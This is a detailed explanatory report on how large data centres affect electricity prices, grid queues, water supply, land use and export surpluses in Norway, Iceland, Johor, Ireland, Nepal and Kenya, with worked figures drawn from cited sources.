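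The supply of clean power can lag far behind demand from data centres, as in Malaysia. Fossil fuels generated 81% of the country's electricity in 2024, and Ember expects its data centres to use 68 TWh in 2030, up from 9 TWh in 2024, according to Eco-Business' *Can Malaysia's AI data centres go green?*. If gas plants supplied all of the extra 59 TWh, they would emit about 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and coal plants would emit more. AirTrunk, an Australian operator, plans 1 MW of rooftop panels at a site in Johor that draws 150 MW. The panels would supply well under 1% of the site's yearly energy, since they produce nothing at night. Rooftop panels can supply a larger share at small sites. Orange Business expects panels on its data centre near Oslo to supply about 3.5% of its yearly use.

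Supporters argue that data centres can still speed up Malaysia's move to clean power because technology companies will pay a premium that other industries cannot afford. A national scheme lets large companies buy electricity directly from renewable generators, but network fees have slowed its uptake, Eco-Business reports. Many data centres buy renewable energy certificates instead. A site can run on coal power and buy cheap certificates from elsewhere, which lowers its reported emissions without adding a renewable power plant nearby.

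Cleaner electricity also leaves the emissions from making servers unchanged. Norway's communications authority attributes 106,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent to the country's data centres in 2024, with 54% from electricity and 36% from computing equipment. Electricity's share would be much larger if the calculation used marginal emissions instead of the Norwegian average. The data centres used about 1.5 TWh that year, and if gas plants abroad had made up for all of it, they would have emitted some 560,000 tonnes.

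### Rivers, pasture and building land

New dams and wind farms reduce emissions but harm the areas around them. A dam can flood a valley, block migrating fish and leave too little water in the river below. Hydro-Québec's La Grande dams, which the company began building in the 1970s, flooded more than 10,000 km² of northern Québec, including Cree hunting grounds, and mercury levels in the reservoirs' fish rose for years afterwards. A data centre that runs on spare output from an old dam requires no new flooding, but it uses up part of the surplus, so the region may need its next power plant sooner.

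Wind farms in northern Norway raise questions about indigenous rights. The Sámi are the indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia, and reindeer herding is central to the culture and income of many of them. Reindeer tend to avoid turbines, roads and power lines, so a herding family can lose much more pasture than a wind farm's foundations cover.

In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula were invalid. It found that the farms would substantially harm herders' ability to practise their culture, a right under Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The 151 turbines kept running while the herders, the owners and the state negotiated. The herders reached settlements in December 2023 and March 2024.

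The Fosen wind farms, though not built for data centres, show how much wind capacity data centres would need. Their combined capacity is about 540 MW. If they produce 37% of that on average, they generate around 1.75 TWh a year, enough for two 100 MW data centres at full power. A gigawatt of data centres would need about five times that wind capacity.

To keep new power plants off sensitive land, Qu and colleagues exclude protected areas, forests, wetlands, steep slopes and, as a precaution, farmland. Their list has no category for indigenous grazing land, so open mountain pasture could count as available. This omission weakens their Nordic results in particular.

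Besteforeldreaksjonen (2026), a Norwegian grandparents' climate campaign, argues that the country should avoid much of this construction. Norway now uses 139 TWh of electricity a year, and official forecasts show use rising by over 50 TWh by 2050. The campaign proposes a net 21 TWh of new generation, another 40 TWh from efficiency, saving and heat from the surroundings, and limits on power for data centres. Its plan would do less damage to nature if the savings were achieved, but 40 TWh is nearly 30% of Norway's current use.

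Data centres account for only a small part of the forecast rise so far. Norway's energy regulator expects their electricity use to grow from 2.5 TWh in 2024 to 6 TWh in 2030, according to the Norwegian Government. The buildings also need much less land than the wind farms that could supply them. But developers often put the largest sites where grid capacity is good and land is cheap, which can mean a forest or a field. A closed factory with a working grid connection is a better choice because the developer can reuse the land and the power lines.

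Under Norwegian planning guidelines, municipalities should give critical digital infrastructure particular weight when different kinds of development compete for land. The government also wants less building in especially important natural areas. It has no measure yet of how data centres affect biodiversity, and says only that one may be of interest in the long term. Without one, planners can compare sites by megawatts and jobs much more easily than by damage to nature.

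### Cooling water in Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor has approved 21 million litres a day of treated water for 19 data centres, which had applied for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The approved amount is about 1% of the 2,034 million litres the state treats each day. This is the amount permitted, although EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) describes it as the amount used. The nearest figure for actual use comes from BIMB Research, a Malaysian investment research firm, in The Star's *Johor data centre water demand to accelerate* (2026). Around 15 data centres were using 18 million litres a day, or 40% of the 45 million they had originally requested.

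The state government has a good case that data centres did not cause its present shortages. Households use 904 million litres a day and industry 635 million. Johor loses or fails to bill 24.1% of its treated water, according to The Star's *Johor eyes alternative water sources as DCs expand* (2025). That is about 490 million litres a day, or 23 times the data centres' allocation. Officials blame drought and El Niño for falling levels at six dams, and say none of the 19 data centres draws on those dams because all are supplied by two treatment plants on the Johor River. That answers the complaint about the dams, but it also means the data centres' demand falls on a single river, which a statewide percentage does not show.

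Future demand is a bigger concern. In August 2025 BIMB Research expected Johor's data centres to need 368 million litres a day by 2030, with their number growing from 17 to 52. The state's water operator has received requests for up to 440 million litres a day until 2035, according to Asia News Network's *Tapping sustainable water solutions amid onward march of data centres in Malaysia*. The 440 million litres is over a fifth of what the state treats now. The approved allocation averages 1.1 million litres per site, while one very large data centre can use more than 15 million, Malaysiakini reports.

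Past requests were between 2.5 and 3.5 times what the data centres later used or the state approved. If the 440 million litres shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 130–175 million, or 6–9% of today's output. This would still require new supply in a state that already needs another 1,000 million litres a day by 2030 for all its users. Building for the full requests could leave households paying for reservoirs and pipes that data centres don't use. The water operator is therefore leaning towards smaller storage units of about 300 million litres a day, which it can add as demand grows. A minister has warned that states sometimes approve projects without considering how much water is available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

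Treated sewage can replace drinking water for cooling data centres. Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based operator, treats five million litres a day in Ulu Tiram and plans to reach 20 million, according to The Star's *Johor data centres turn to recycled water* (2026). Computility Technology treats four million litres a day at Gelang Patah. Ramli Paiman, who led a protest against that site in February 2026, said in July that he no longer worried about water because the company had told him it used wastewater. In Ulu Tiram, where the taps sometimes run low, a church worker still feared the local data centre would cut off her supply.

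Recycling has limits because the treatment plants use electricity for pumps and filters, and cleaned sewage that evaporates in a cooling tower no longer flows back to the river. A third operator, DayOne, takes untreated water from the Tebrau River, which reduces demand on the public treatment plants but not on the river. Johor stopped approving the less efficient Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres in late 2025. National guidelines now favour reclaimed water where it is available, or air cooling that discharges no water.

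In drier regions, a data centre with its own power plant can add to the water problem because both may need water. Qu and colleagues estimate that water constraints raise the construction cost of such sites in West Asia by up to $1.50 per watt.

### Cold air and waste heat

A cold climate reduces a data centre's electricity use, so the benefit does not depend on how anyone counts emissions. Engineers measure a site's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers draw 125 MW, the whole site might draw 162.5 MW in a hot place, a ratio of 1.3, and 137.5 MW in a cold one, a ratio of 1.1. The cold site would then use 219,000 MWh less a year. If gas plants would have supplied that electricity, the saving avoids about 81,000 tonnes of CO₂. The benefit is smaller for the most efficient large operators, who already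 reach ratios near 1.1.

Reusing the heat could save more, but most large sites are far from anyone who needs it. Nine of Norway's 18 largest data centres recover heat, mainly in local systems, according to industry figures cited by the Norwegian Government. This count doesn't show how much heat they reuse, so a data centre that warms its own offices could count the same as one that heats thousands of homes.

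The best examples of data centres heating homes are in Oslo, where a district heating network can carry hot water to buildings. Stack Infrastructure's data centre at Ulven contributes heat for 5,000 homes. Skygard, a data centre under construction in the city, should be able to heat up to 12,000 flats. If each flat needs 8 MWh of heat a year, 12,000 flats need 96,000 MWh, about as much as an 11 MW data centre gives off in a year.

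Many Norwegian homes use electric heating, so heat recovered from data centres can free hydropower for export. Replacing 96,000 MWh of electric heating would avoid up to 35,000 tonnes of CO₂ abroad if the exports displaced gas-fired power. The net saving is lower because the recovered heat is fairly low in temperature, and operators often need heat pumps, which use electricity, to raise it.

Elsewhere, the main obstacle is the lack of pipes and heat storage. The data centre and the heating company also have to agree on a price, who pays for the equipment, and what happens if one of them pulls out. Location makes this harder for the biggest sites. A 100 MW data centre gives off enough heat for about 110,000 flats of the kind assumed above, which is more than any town in northern Norway has, and those flats would need much less heat in summer.

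## Who goes short of power in the host region?

A large data centre can leave other customers short of power by raising the wholesale price in its price zone, by holding grid capacity that another business wants, or by using water and generating capacity that the region needs in a dry year or a cold week. Economists call this crowding out, which means that one user's demand prevents another's or makes it more expensive. In Norway and Ireland, households mainly risk higher bills, and the customers that go without power are mostly businesses that want to connect or expand.

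### How a constant load raises the price for everyone

Wholesale markets rank power stations from cheapest to most expensive (the merit order), and the last station needed to meet demand sets the price that all of them receive. In a small price zone, for example, wind and river plants might supply up to 500 MW at $5 per MWh, a reservoir another 300 MW at $30, and gas plants a further 400 MW at $80. The table shows what happens when a data centre adds a constant 100 MW of demand.

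| Hour | Demand and price before | Demand and price after | Extra cost to existing customers, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 450 MW, $5 | 550 MW, $30 | $11,250 |
| Ordinary day | 650 MW, $30 | 750 MW, $30 | none |
| Winter evening | 780 MW, $30 | 880 MW, $80 | $39,000 |

On the winter evening, the data centre pays $8,000 an hour for its own power, and the other customers together pay $39,000 an hour more than before. Five hundred such hours a year would cost the other customers an extra $19.5 million. That money goes to the generators, so some of it stays in the region if the state or local councils own them.

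Real supply curves have many more steps, so price rises are usually smaller and more frequent. The owner of a hydropower dam can save water for later, so it asks for roughly what it could earn in a future hour. A load that runs all year leaves less water for the winter, so owners ask for more even on an ordinary day.

Neighbouring zones share the price rise unless the export lines are full, in which case it stays within the zone. OpenAI's planned Stargate Norway site in Narvik would draw 230 MW, or 13–15% of the 1,500–1,800 MW that northern Norway can normally export, according to *Research Design for Analyzing Impact of a 230 MW AI Data Center* (Kreutz, Kokkula and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how to simulate the effect on prices but does not estimate it.

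### What data centres cost Irish households

The best-known estimate of how data centres affect household bills comes from Ireland, where they use more than 22% of the electricity and gas plants often set the price. In *The Cost of Data Centres* (May 2026), the ecological economist Seán Fearon calculates that households paid €715 million more for electricity between 2015 and 2023 because of data centres, or about €360 for the average household (€40 a year). Two campaign groups that want to stop new data centres, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, published the study.

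Fearon uses data from the Irish grid operator and a European database of wholesale prices to estimate how the price of electricity changes as residual demand rises. Residual demand is the demand left for other power stations once wind and solar farms have supplied what they can. He then compares actual prices with those in a hypothetical Ireland without data centres, where wind covers demand more often and gas sets the price in fewer hours.

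The effect is largest when gas is expensive. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, data centres added 8.5% to household bills, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland*. The poorest households paid an extra €209 between 2021 and 2023. The study's three scenarios for data-centre growth would cost the average household €295, €461 or €644 over 2025–2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*.

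The direction of the effect is hard to dispute because it follows from the merit order. FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service, also cites research from other countries indicating that data-centre demand can raise consumer prices. The size of the effect is much less certain. Fearon calls all the results estimates, and RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households* also presents them as a modelling exercise.

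The accuracy of the €715 million estimate depends heavily on what else would be different in an Ireland without data centres. Data-centre companies commonly defend their effect on bills by pointing to the wind and solar farms they help to finance and the network charges they pay. If some of those wind farms would not exist without data centres, prices in an Ireland without them would be higher than in a model that keeps every wind farm, and the estimate would be too high. The network's fixed costs would also be shared among fewer customers. Friends of the Earth Ireland answers that data centres have consumed almost all the new renewable capacity of recent years. If so, the new wind farms did little to reduce everyone else's dependence on gas.

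### Norwegian prices and the fixed-price scheme

Norwegian households pay about 1 krone (ten euro cents) per kilowatt-hour in the south and around 0.3 kroner in the north, according to Kayser-Bril in *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*. Since October 2025, they have been able to choose a fixed price of 0.5 kroner instead. The government set aside almost €1 billion for the scheme until the end of 2026, and the fixed price could rise to as much as 0.77 kroner.

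If a data centre pushes up the wholesale price, the bills of households on the fixed price don't change, because the state pays the difference. If the wholesale price rose by 10 øre per kWh, a home that uses 16,000 kWh a year would cost the state another 1,600 kroner. Taxpayers therefore pay part of the cost, and small businesses and households outside the scheme pay the rest directly. In the north, the scheme is of little use while the market price is well below 50 øre per kWh, but it would protect households there if new demand pushed the price above that level.

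During the energy crisis of 2021–22, Norwegian households cut their winter electricity use by 11.4% on average, according to a study cited by Kreutz and colleagues. They responded to months of high prices but hardly at all to hourly changes. Households on the fixed-price scheme have much less reason to save, so businesses would have to make more of the cuts in the next crisis.

### Norway's queue

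Statnett, the state company that runs Norway's main grid, decides which large customers can connect. The table shows its figures for data centres in November 2026, as reported in Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). The right-hand column is based on the assumption that data centres use 70% of their capacity on average, which Norway's energy regulator, NVE, also uses in its forecasts.

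| Stage | Capacity, MW | Yearly use at 70%, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 800 | 4.9 |
| Capacity reserved | 4,200 | 25.8 |
| In the queue | 9,100 | 55.8 |
| Inquiries | 18,000 | 110.4 |
| Total | 32,100 | 196.8 |

Norway's peak demand is just over 25,000 MW, and the country now uses 139 TWh a year. CFi.CN's *挪威数据中心需求远超峰值 电网预留暂停至2027年* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives another count of the queue, 10,800 MW, and the same figures for the other stages. On either count, data centres have asked for more power than Norway has ever used at one time. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Statnett* (2026) reports that requests made in 2026 alone, by data centres and other customers together, exceed the country's record consumption. The energy minister called the volume of requests "spinnvilt mye", roughly "insanely much".

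Most of these data centres will not exist by 2030, and many never will. NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) explains how the regulator turns grid reservations into a forecast. In March 2026, data centres had reserved 3,500 MW. If developers built everything, it would use

3,500 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 = 21.5 TWh a year.

NVE nevertheless expects all Norwegian data centres to use only about 8 TWh in 2030, up from 3.3 TWh in 2025. It assumes that a project takes five years on average from reservation to the end of its first building stage. An AI site then needs another three years to reach full operation, and a cloud site five. NVE also gives each project a probability: 25% if it has only a reservation, 50% once its owner has decided to invest, and 75% once construction has started. It doesn't count projects in the queue.

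The percentages are NVE's judgement, and few data-centre projects have dropped out so far. But developers later shelved many of the large data centres they announced in Norway in 2019, and the same has happened more recently with hydrogen plants and battery factories. NVE warns that today's data-centre companies are better funded, so the share that gets built could be higher this time. Its forecast for 2030 is a third above the 6 TWh that the Norwegian Government had cited.

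Joining the queue is free, Reynir Jóhannesson, head of the Norwegian data-centre trade association, says in an interview in *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026). This helps to explain the queue's length, because a developer can apply in several places for a data centre that it will build in only one. In the same article, the industry describes much of the queue as "air". The article also cites a forecast that the capacity already reserved will cover most of the industry's growth.

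### Who loses a place on the grid

Norway has generally given out grid capacity on a first-come, first-served basis, so a data centre that never opens can still keep other businesses waiting. In 2023 Nammo, the country's largest ammunition maker, complained that power it needed for an expansion had gone to a TikTok data centre. Kayser-Bril reports that Nammo has since begun building its new factory. Since July 2026 the government has had powers to put some customers first for reasons of national security (CMS, *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation*, 2026), a change that helps arms makers more than businesses such as sawmills.

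Data centres held 3.2 GW, or 40%, of the capacity that customers had reserved in the Norwegian grid, according to Teknologirådet, a public body that advises parliament on technology. Other customers held the rest, and some of their projects fail for reasons unrelated to data centres. *Norway Ammonia Plant Plans Dropped as Company Eyes Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the developer of a planned ammonia plant in Sauda, in south-western Norway, lost its grid allocation after delays and is now considering a data centre on the site.

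Companies can also reserve more grid capacity than they use. In West London, many data centres hold large amounts of capacity for future expansion, which blocks others from connecting, according to research cited by Kreutz and colleagues. Norway's data centres used an average of about 377 MW in 2025, less than half of the 800 MW of capacity connected by November 2026, partly because new sites fill up gradually.

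Datasenterindustrien (2026), the trade association that Jóhannesson heads, told Statnett in April that it supports taking capacity back from projects that make no progress, but it objected to making fully zoned land an absolute condition for a place in the queue. Tore Strandskog, of the employers' federation NHO, wants stricter entry rules and a fee for queuing, which he argues in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* (2026) could clear Norway's queue within months. In March 2026 the government and Statnett told Argus that they were still committed to treating all types of customer alike (*Nordic data centres to support power demand growth*, 2026). By November Statnett had paused new reservations for data centres until August 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

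Statnett must by law keep capacity free for anyone who needs less than 5 MW, which covers homes, shops and many fish-processing plants. Businesses just above the limit lack this protection and have to queue alongside projects a hundred times their size. In eastern Finnmark, in the far north-east, Statnett recently lowered the limit to 1 MW to protect supply to existing and new customers, so a 3 MW fish plant there no longer has the protection it would have elsewhere in Norway.

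### Dry years and cold evenings in northern Norway

A region can have a power surplus over the year and still run short. *Svar på brev* (2026), a letter from Statnett to the regulator, describes this risk for northern Norway. The northern price zone generates about 28 TWh in a normal year and uses about 20 TWh, leaving a surplus of 8 TWh. Nearly all of its generation depends on the weather. In Statnett's models, output ranges from 23 TWh in the driest year to 32 TWh in the wettest, so at today's demand even the driest year leaves a surplus of 3 TWh.

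Two large projects would use up that margin. Equinor plans to run its gas-processing plant at Melkøya on grid power instead of its own gas turbines, and OpenAI's site in Narvik needs 230 MW. Together they would add 580 MW of demand, more of it from the gas plant than from the data centre. This new demand and the closure of Melkøya's gas power station would worsen the yearly balance by 4.5 TWh. Without new generation, there would then be a shortfall of about 1.5 TWh in the driest year.

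If every customer with reserved capacity in northern Norway built its project, demand would rise by about 16 TWh, turning a surplus of 8 TWh into a deficit of 8 TWh. Average prices would be considerably higher than in Sweden or southern Norway. Statnett thinks high prices would probably prevent so large a deficit, either by making some new projects unprofitable or by leading new customers that can pay more to displace existing ones. It does not know which would happen, because it does not know how much each customer can afford.

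AI companies can probably afford to pay more for electricity than most other users. In the earlier example, each chip accounted for 1.5 kilowatts and rented for $2.40 an hour, so its owner could pay up to $1,600 per MWh before the electricity cost more than the rent. A smelter needs about 14 MWh to make a tonne of aluminium. If the metal sells for $2,800 a tonne, electricity above $200 per MWh costs more than the metal is worth, before the smelter has paid for anything else. CFi.CN reports that Norwegian winter prices could rise to about €290 per MWh in a dry year. At that price, the smelter would have good reason to stop, but the data centre would not. A long-term power contract protects the smelter only until the contract expires, and even before then the owner may earn more by reselling the electricity than by making aluminium.

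Cold evenings pose a different problem from dry years. Demand in the far north peaks in clear, freezing weather, when the wind often drops, so Statnett assumes no wind power will be available in those hours. From Ofoten northwards, local plants can supply about 1,200 MW in winter and the lines can bring in another 1,050 MW, for a total of 2,250 MW. Demand already peaks at 1,550 MW, which leaves 700 MW. That is enough for roughly 850 MW of new customers, because they don't all reach their peak at the same time.

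Statnett had earlier estimated that room at 1,000 MW. In April 2026, after the new calculation, it stopped reserving capacity for large industry in this part of the country. It also simulated further growth in demand. With growth of about 1,000 MW, shortages rarely caused power cuts, though supply was very tight in some dry winters. With growth of more than 1,400 MW, some customers were cut off for 7–8% of an average winter, and for the whole winter in dry years. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the simulation included equipment on the line to Finland that will probably not be ready until 2032.

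Northern Norway is a single price zone, which makes a shortage harder to manage. A shortage in the far north raises wholesale prices in the southern part of the zone too. In Statnett's simulation, the market then disconnected factories in Rana and Mosjøen, but this did not relieve the shortage because they are south of the overloaded line. Statnett is studying whether to split the zone in two. Customers in the far north would then see higher prices in a shortage, and factories further south could keep running.

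Forecasts of a national shortage have changed several times. OE Digital's *Southern Norway Seen Tipping into Power Deficit by 2026* reports that Statnett once expected Norway's surplus to shrink from 15 TWh to 3 TWh in 2026, with a deficit in the south. By 2024 Statnett no longer expected a national deficit this decade, because industry was switching to electricity more slowly than planned, according to Reuters' *Norway power grid operator lowers demand outlook, deficit projection* (2024). *Norway's green energy industry sector stalling*, from the Norwegian certification and advisory company DNV, forecasts a deficit starting around 2030, with net imports of up to 5 TWh a year in the early 2030s. In a given year, rain and snow can matter more than these longer-term trends. In Solarplaza's *Beyond average prices* (2026), a manager at the Nord Pool power exchange says that 2026 has been particularly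 dry and reservoirs are low.

### Iceland has no neighbour to buy from

Unlike Norway, Iceland can't import power when it runs short, so every megawatt-hour a data centre uses there is one that a home, smelter or fish factory has to do without. A 100 MW data centre at full power would take more than 4% of the roughly 20 TWh the country uses each year.

Iceland's power system is already running at full capacity, according to Blöchliger's OECD chapter, *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change*. Some power companies have reduced deliveries to large industrial customers when supply fell short, and some have turned away new industrial projects. In the winter of 2021–22, low reservoirs led Landsvirkjun, the national power company, to cut deliveries to smelters, data centres and fishmeal factories. Some of the fishmeal factories burned oil instead. The Federation of Icelandic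 Industries and the grid operator estimate that cuts cost the country around 0.5% of GDP a year, mostly in lost exports. The federation wants new power stations, so it has an interest in a high figure.

Households lose less because the cuts fall on large customers, many of whose contracts allow them. Electricity prices for future delivery are rising but still fairly low. Iceland's isolated grid makes it vulnerable in a dry year but also protects it from foreign gas prices, which have pushed up bills in Ireland.

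Part of Iceland's problem is the grid. A large hydropower plant in the east can't run at full output because the lines to the populous south-west are too weak, and a bottleneck in the north limits geothermal power. A data centre near the eastern plant could use some of its unused capacity without taking power from anyone in Reykjavík. But Iceland has a single price zone, so electricity is no cheaper near the plant than in the capital, and companies have no price incentive to build in the east.

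Iceland's power companies have also begun to choose between customers. In 2024 they did not renew contracts with cryptocurrency miners, and they now prefer AI and fish farming. Landsvirkjun does not plan to supply new aluminium smelters. An AI data centre can therefore grow without new generation if another industry shrinks or stays as it is.

### Surpluses that last for a season or a night

Nepal has surplus electricity during the monsoon and a deficit in the dry months. Nearly all of its 4,400 MW of generating capacity is hydropower. During the monsoon it wastes up to 1,000 MW, even after exporting 850 MW to India and Bangladesh, according to Nepali Times' *How feasible for Nepal to get on data centre bandwagon?*. The energy minister, Biraj Bhakta Shrestha, wants data centres and other large customers to absorb the surplus, because household kitchens can't use thousands of extra megawatts.

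Nepal has surplus power during the monsoon, but a data centre needs power all year. If the surplus lasted four months, a 100 MW site could draw about 290,000 MWh from it, a third of its yearly need. For the other eight months, the site would have to stand idle or compete with households and factories for scarce power. Some of the surplus is wasted because power lines are weak, so the site would also have to be in a valley with power to spare. One data centre near Kathmandu already burns diesel to keep its supply steady, and its neighbours have complained about the noise and pollution.

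Dileep Agrawal of the internet provider WorldLink, a leading supporter of the idea, argues that Nepal could earn more by exporting compute than by building expensive lines to sell power to its neighbours. This would make most sense for electricity that now has no buyer, and more sense still if data centres helped pay for solar farms or for reservoirs filled by pumping water uphill, which could supply power in the dry months.

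Kenya's geothermal plants run around the clock. Operators have at times vented steam at night for lack of demand, yet the evening peak strains the system. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, announced a geothermal data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, which would start at 100 MW and could later grow to 1 GW. The first 100 MW could use steam that would otherwise be vented at night, but it would also add 100 MW to the evening peak. A gigawatt would equal about 40% of the country's peak demand, far more than spare night-time steam could supply.

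### When a large buyer pays for new supply

Supporters of data centres argue that a large, steady customer can leave everyone else better off. It can sign a contract long enough for a bank to finance a new power station, and it can share the fixed costs of the grid. For example, if a network costs $100 million a year to run and customers use 5 TWh, they pay $20 per MWh. A 100 MW data centre that pays the same charge adds 0.876 TWh and lowers the charge to about $17. But if serving the data centre requires new lines that cost $30 million a year, the charge rises to about $22. The other customers gain only if the new lines cost less than about $17.5 million a year, or if the data centre pays for them.

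Iceland is the clearest case of large buyers paying for new generation. In the 1960s it decided to develop its rivers to power export industries, and the Búrfell hydropower plant opened in 1969 with an aluminium smelter as its main customer. Households alone would have needed far smaller plants. Generation quadrupled between 1995 and 2015 as more smelters arrived. Blöchliger credits abundant low-cost energy with supporting Icelandic households' high living standards.

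Iceland built its smelters and dams together, so new demand used to come with new supply. Growth in generation has since slowed to just over 1% a year, and the next power stations should open around 2028. A power project can need about 20 permits from roughly a dozen agencies, and landowners and environmental groups often appeal. A data centre that arrives before the new stations open has to take power from existing customers, even if it is willing to sign a long contract.

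Northern Norway faces the same delay. The companies behind Melkøya and Narvik have made their final investment decisions, but the wind farms meant to offset the projects' demand are behind schedule. Statnett finds that more local generation would quickly bring prices down and that new power lines alone can't solve the problem. CFi.CN reports that the Norwegian government wants data-centre companies to help build offshore wind farms and gas plants with carbon capture, but these take many years to complete. The Narvik site was due to open at the end of 2026.

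## Does it cause or relieve shortages elsewhere?

A 100 MW data centre built in Norway instead of London leaves 100 MW of room on London's power lines. It also uses up to 0.876 TWh of electricity a year, some of which Norway might otherwise have exported to Britain, so Britain as a whole may have no more electricity to spare. Supporters of computation transfer tend to discuss local grid capacity, while critics discuss lost exports, so they are often describing different shortages.

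### Room on crowded grids

Siting data centres elsewhere could relieve heavy electricity demand in Europe's main hubs. In 2023 data centres used between 33% and 42% of all electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, and almost 80% in Dublin, according to Ember's *Grids for data centres*. Restrictions in Ireland, the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively banned new sites, and developers have started to look elsewhere. Ember expects the share of Europe's data-centre capacity in these four cities and Paris to fall from 62% to 55% in 2030 and 51% in 2035.

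The hubs' load will still grow. Ember expects European data centres to use 168 TWh in 2030, up from 96 TWh in 2024. If the hubs' share of electricity use matches their share of capacity, they used about 60 TWh in 2024 and will use about 92 TWh in 2030. They would use 104 TWh in 2030 if they kept their 62% share. The shift to other places therefore cuts their 2030 demand by about 12 TWh, equal to a constant load of nearly 1,400 MW, but their grids will have to supply data centres with about 50% more electricity than in 2024.

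When a data centre goes elsewhere, the grid capacity it would have used stays free only if no one is queuing for it. Otherwise it goes to the next customer, which could be a housing estate or another data centre. Suppose a hub's grid company can connect 300 MW a year and has 3,000 MW waiting. If a 300 MW data centre leaves the queue and goes to Norway, everyone behind it connects a year sooner, but the load on the hub's lines still grows by 300 MW a year until the queue is empty.

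Queues can refill quickly. Norway's data-centre queue was 5.4 GW in March 2026, according to Argus, and 8.8 GW in October, according to Øvrebø (2026) in *Strømforbruket*, even though reserved capacity grew by 0.7 GW between those dates. Many of those applications are speculative, but the crowded hubs also have far more applicants than room. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest hub, the utility Dominion Energy reported in 2025 that it had more than 40 GW of data-centre projects at some stage of contracting, so sending one 100 MW site elsewhere makes almost no difference there.

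Chen and colleagues roughly compare the strain on different places by dividing data centres' projected demand in 2030 by each region's total generating capacity. Ireland scores almost 0.5 and Virginia between 0.2 and 0.3, while Texas and Japan score below 0.1. On this measure, an American company could relieve Virginia by building in Texas, without leaving the country. However, the index leaves out electricity from neighbouring regions, and Virginia imports a lot.

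Relief lasts longest where a government or grid company refuses to give the spare capacity to another data centre. Sites abroad help by making that refusal easier to sustain, because companies have somewhere else to go. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, nevertheless regards their departure as a risk and warned the Irish government of a possible "mass exodus" of data centres. Qu and colleagues estimate that computation transfer would connect over 95% of delayed capacity, but this would relieve data-centre companies, and a hub's other customers may see little benefit.

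Developers that move to find spare grid capacity can also crowd the grid in the new location. Belgium's grid operators have raised concerns about a sharp increase in applications for very large connections in Flanders, apparently from companies that could not get power in the Netherlands or Germany. Denmark built substations early to attract data centres, and its data centre capacity grew by 26% a year for five years. Ember expects growth to slow to 12% a year over the next five as the grid fills up in the most popular areas.

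Developers do not always choose places with spare power. In Norway, most want to build in the south-east and south-west, where electricity is most expensive, because workers and fibre are easier to get there, according to Statnett. Norway's cables to Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also begin in the south-west, so data centres there compete directly with exports for electricity.

### How far the Nordic surplus could fall

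The Nordic countries together export more electricity than they import. *Aktuella tendenser i kraftsystemet* (2026), a study by Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, projects that their average surplus will fall from 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh in 2030. The operator simulated each year with the weather of 35 past years, and the region runs a deficit in some of those weather years.

Data centres are a small part of the demand behind this fall. The table shows what the study assumes for Sweden.

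| Swedish electricity use, TWh | 2026 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 48 | 62 | +14 |
| Hydrogen | 0 | 13 | +13 |
| Data centres | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Transport | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Losses and other uses | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Homes and services | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Total | 137 | 177 | +40 |

Across the four Nordic countries in the study, demand rises by 101 TWh and generation by about 77 TWh, mostly from onshore wind and solar. Argus reports that Statnett has projected Nordic data centres will use 28 TWh in 2030, up from 8 TWh in 2024. If that growth is steady, about 13 TWh of it comes between 2026 and 2030, or 13% of the 101 TWh rise in demand.

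How much data centres contribute to the shrinking surplus depends on the method of calculation. If the 24 TWh fall is divided among all new users in proportion to their demand, data centres account for about 3 TWh. If no new data centres were built but every planned wind farm was, the surplus in 2030 would be 13 TWh larger, which is more than half of the fall. That figure is probably too high, because investors would build fewer wind farms if they expected fewer customers.

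Svenska kraftnät says the study is a planning exercise, not a forecast. It deliberately assumes high demand so that the grid will be ready if that demand comes. Electricity use by Swedish hydrogen production would have to rise from almost nothing to 13 TWh in four years, and a delay there could preserve as much of the surplus as a complete halt to new data centres. The operator had already lowered its demand figures from the year before, and according to Argus, it did so for every large-consuming sector except data centres.

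Rising prices may slow the growth too. In the study, the price in Sweden's northernmost zone exceeds €100 per MWh in 10% of hours in 2030, up from 1% in 2026, and the zone's average surplus of 14 TWh becomes a deficit of 1 TWh. Anders Strand Ryssdal, an analyst at the consultancy Thema quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Ekspert*, expects prices in northern Norway to rise too, approaching those in the rest of the Nordic region towards 2030. A company that builds in the north for its cheap electricity could lose much of that advantage within a few years of opening.

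### Norway's share of the fall

Norway's energy regulator, NVE, expects the country's electricity surplus in a year of typical weather to shrink from about 15 TWh to 4 TWh by 2030 (Pedersen, 2026, *Data centres could push Norway into a power deficit by 2032*). Data centres are expected to use about 5 TWh more by then. Without that increase, and with the same generation, the surplus would still fall to 9 TWh, because cars, ferries and offshore oil and gas platforms are also switching to electricity. In Statnett's October 2026 scenarios, data centres likewise account for roughly half of the growth in Norwegian demand, and use between 8 and 13 TWh in 2031.

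According to CFi.CN, new demand from data centres and other users could make Norway's net electricity exports much smaller in 2030 than in 2027 if rain and snow are normal. In a dry year, Norway could become a net importer.

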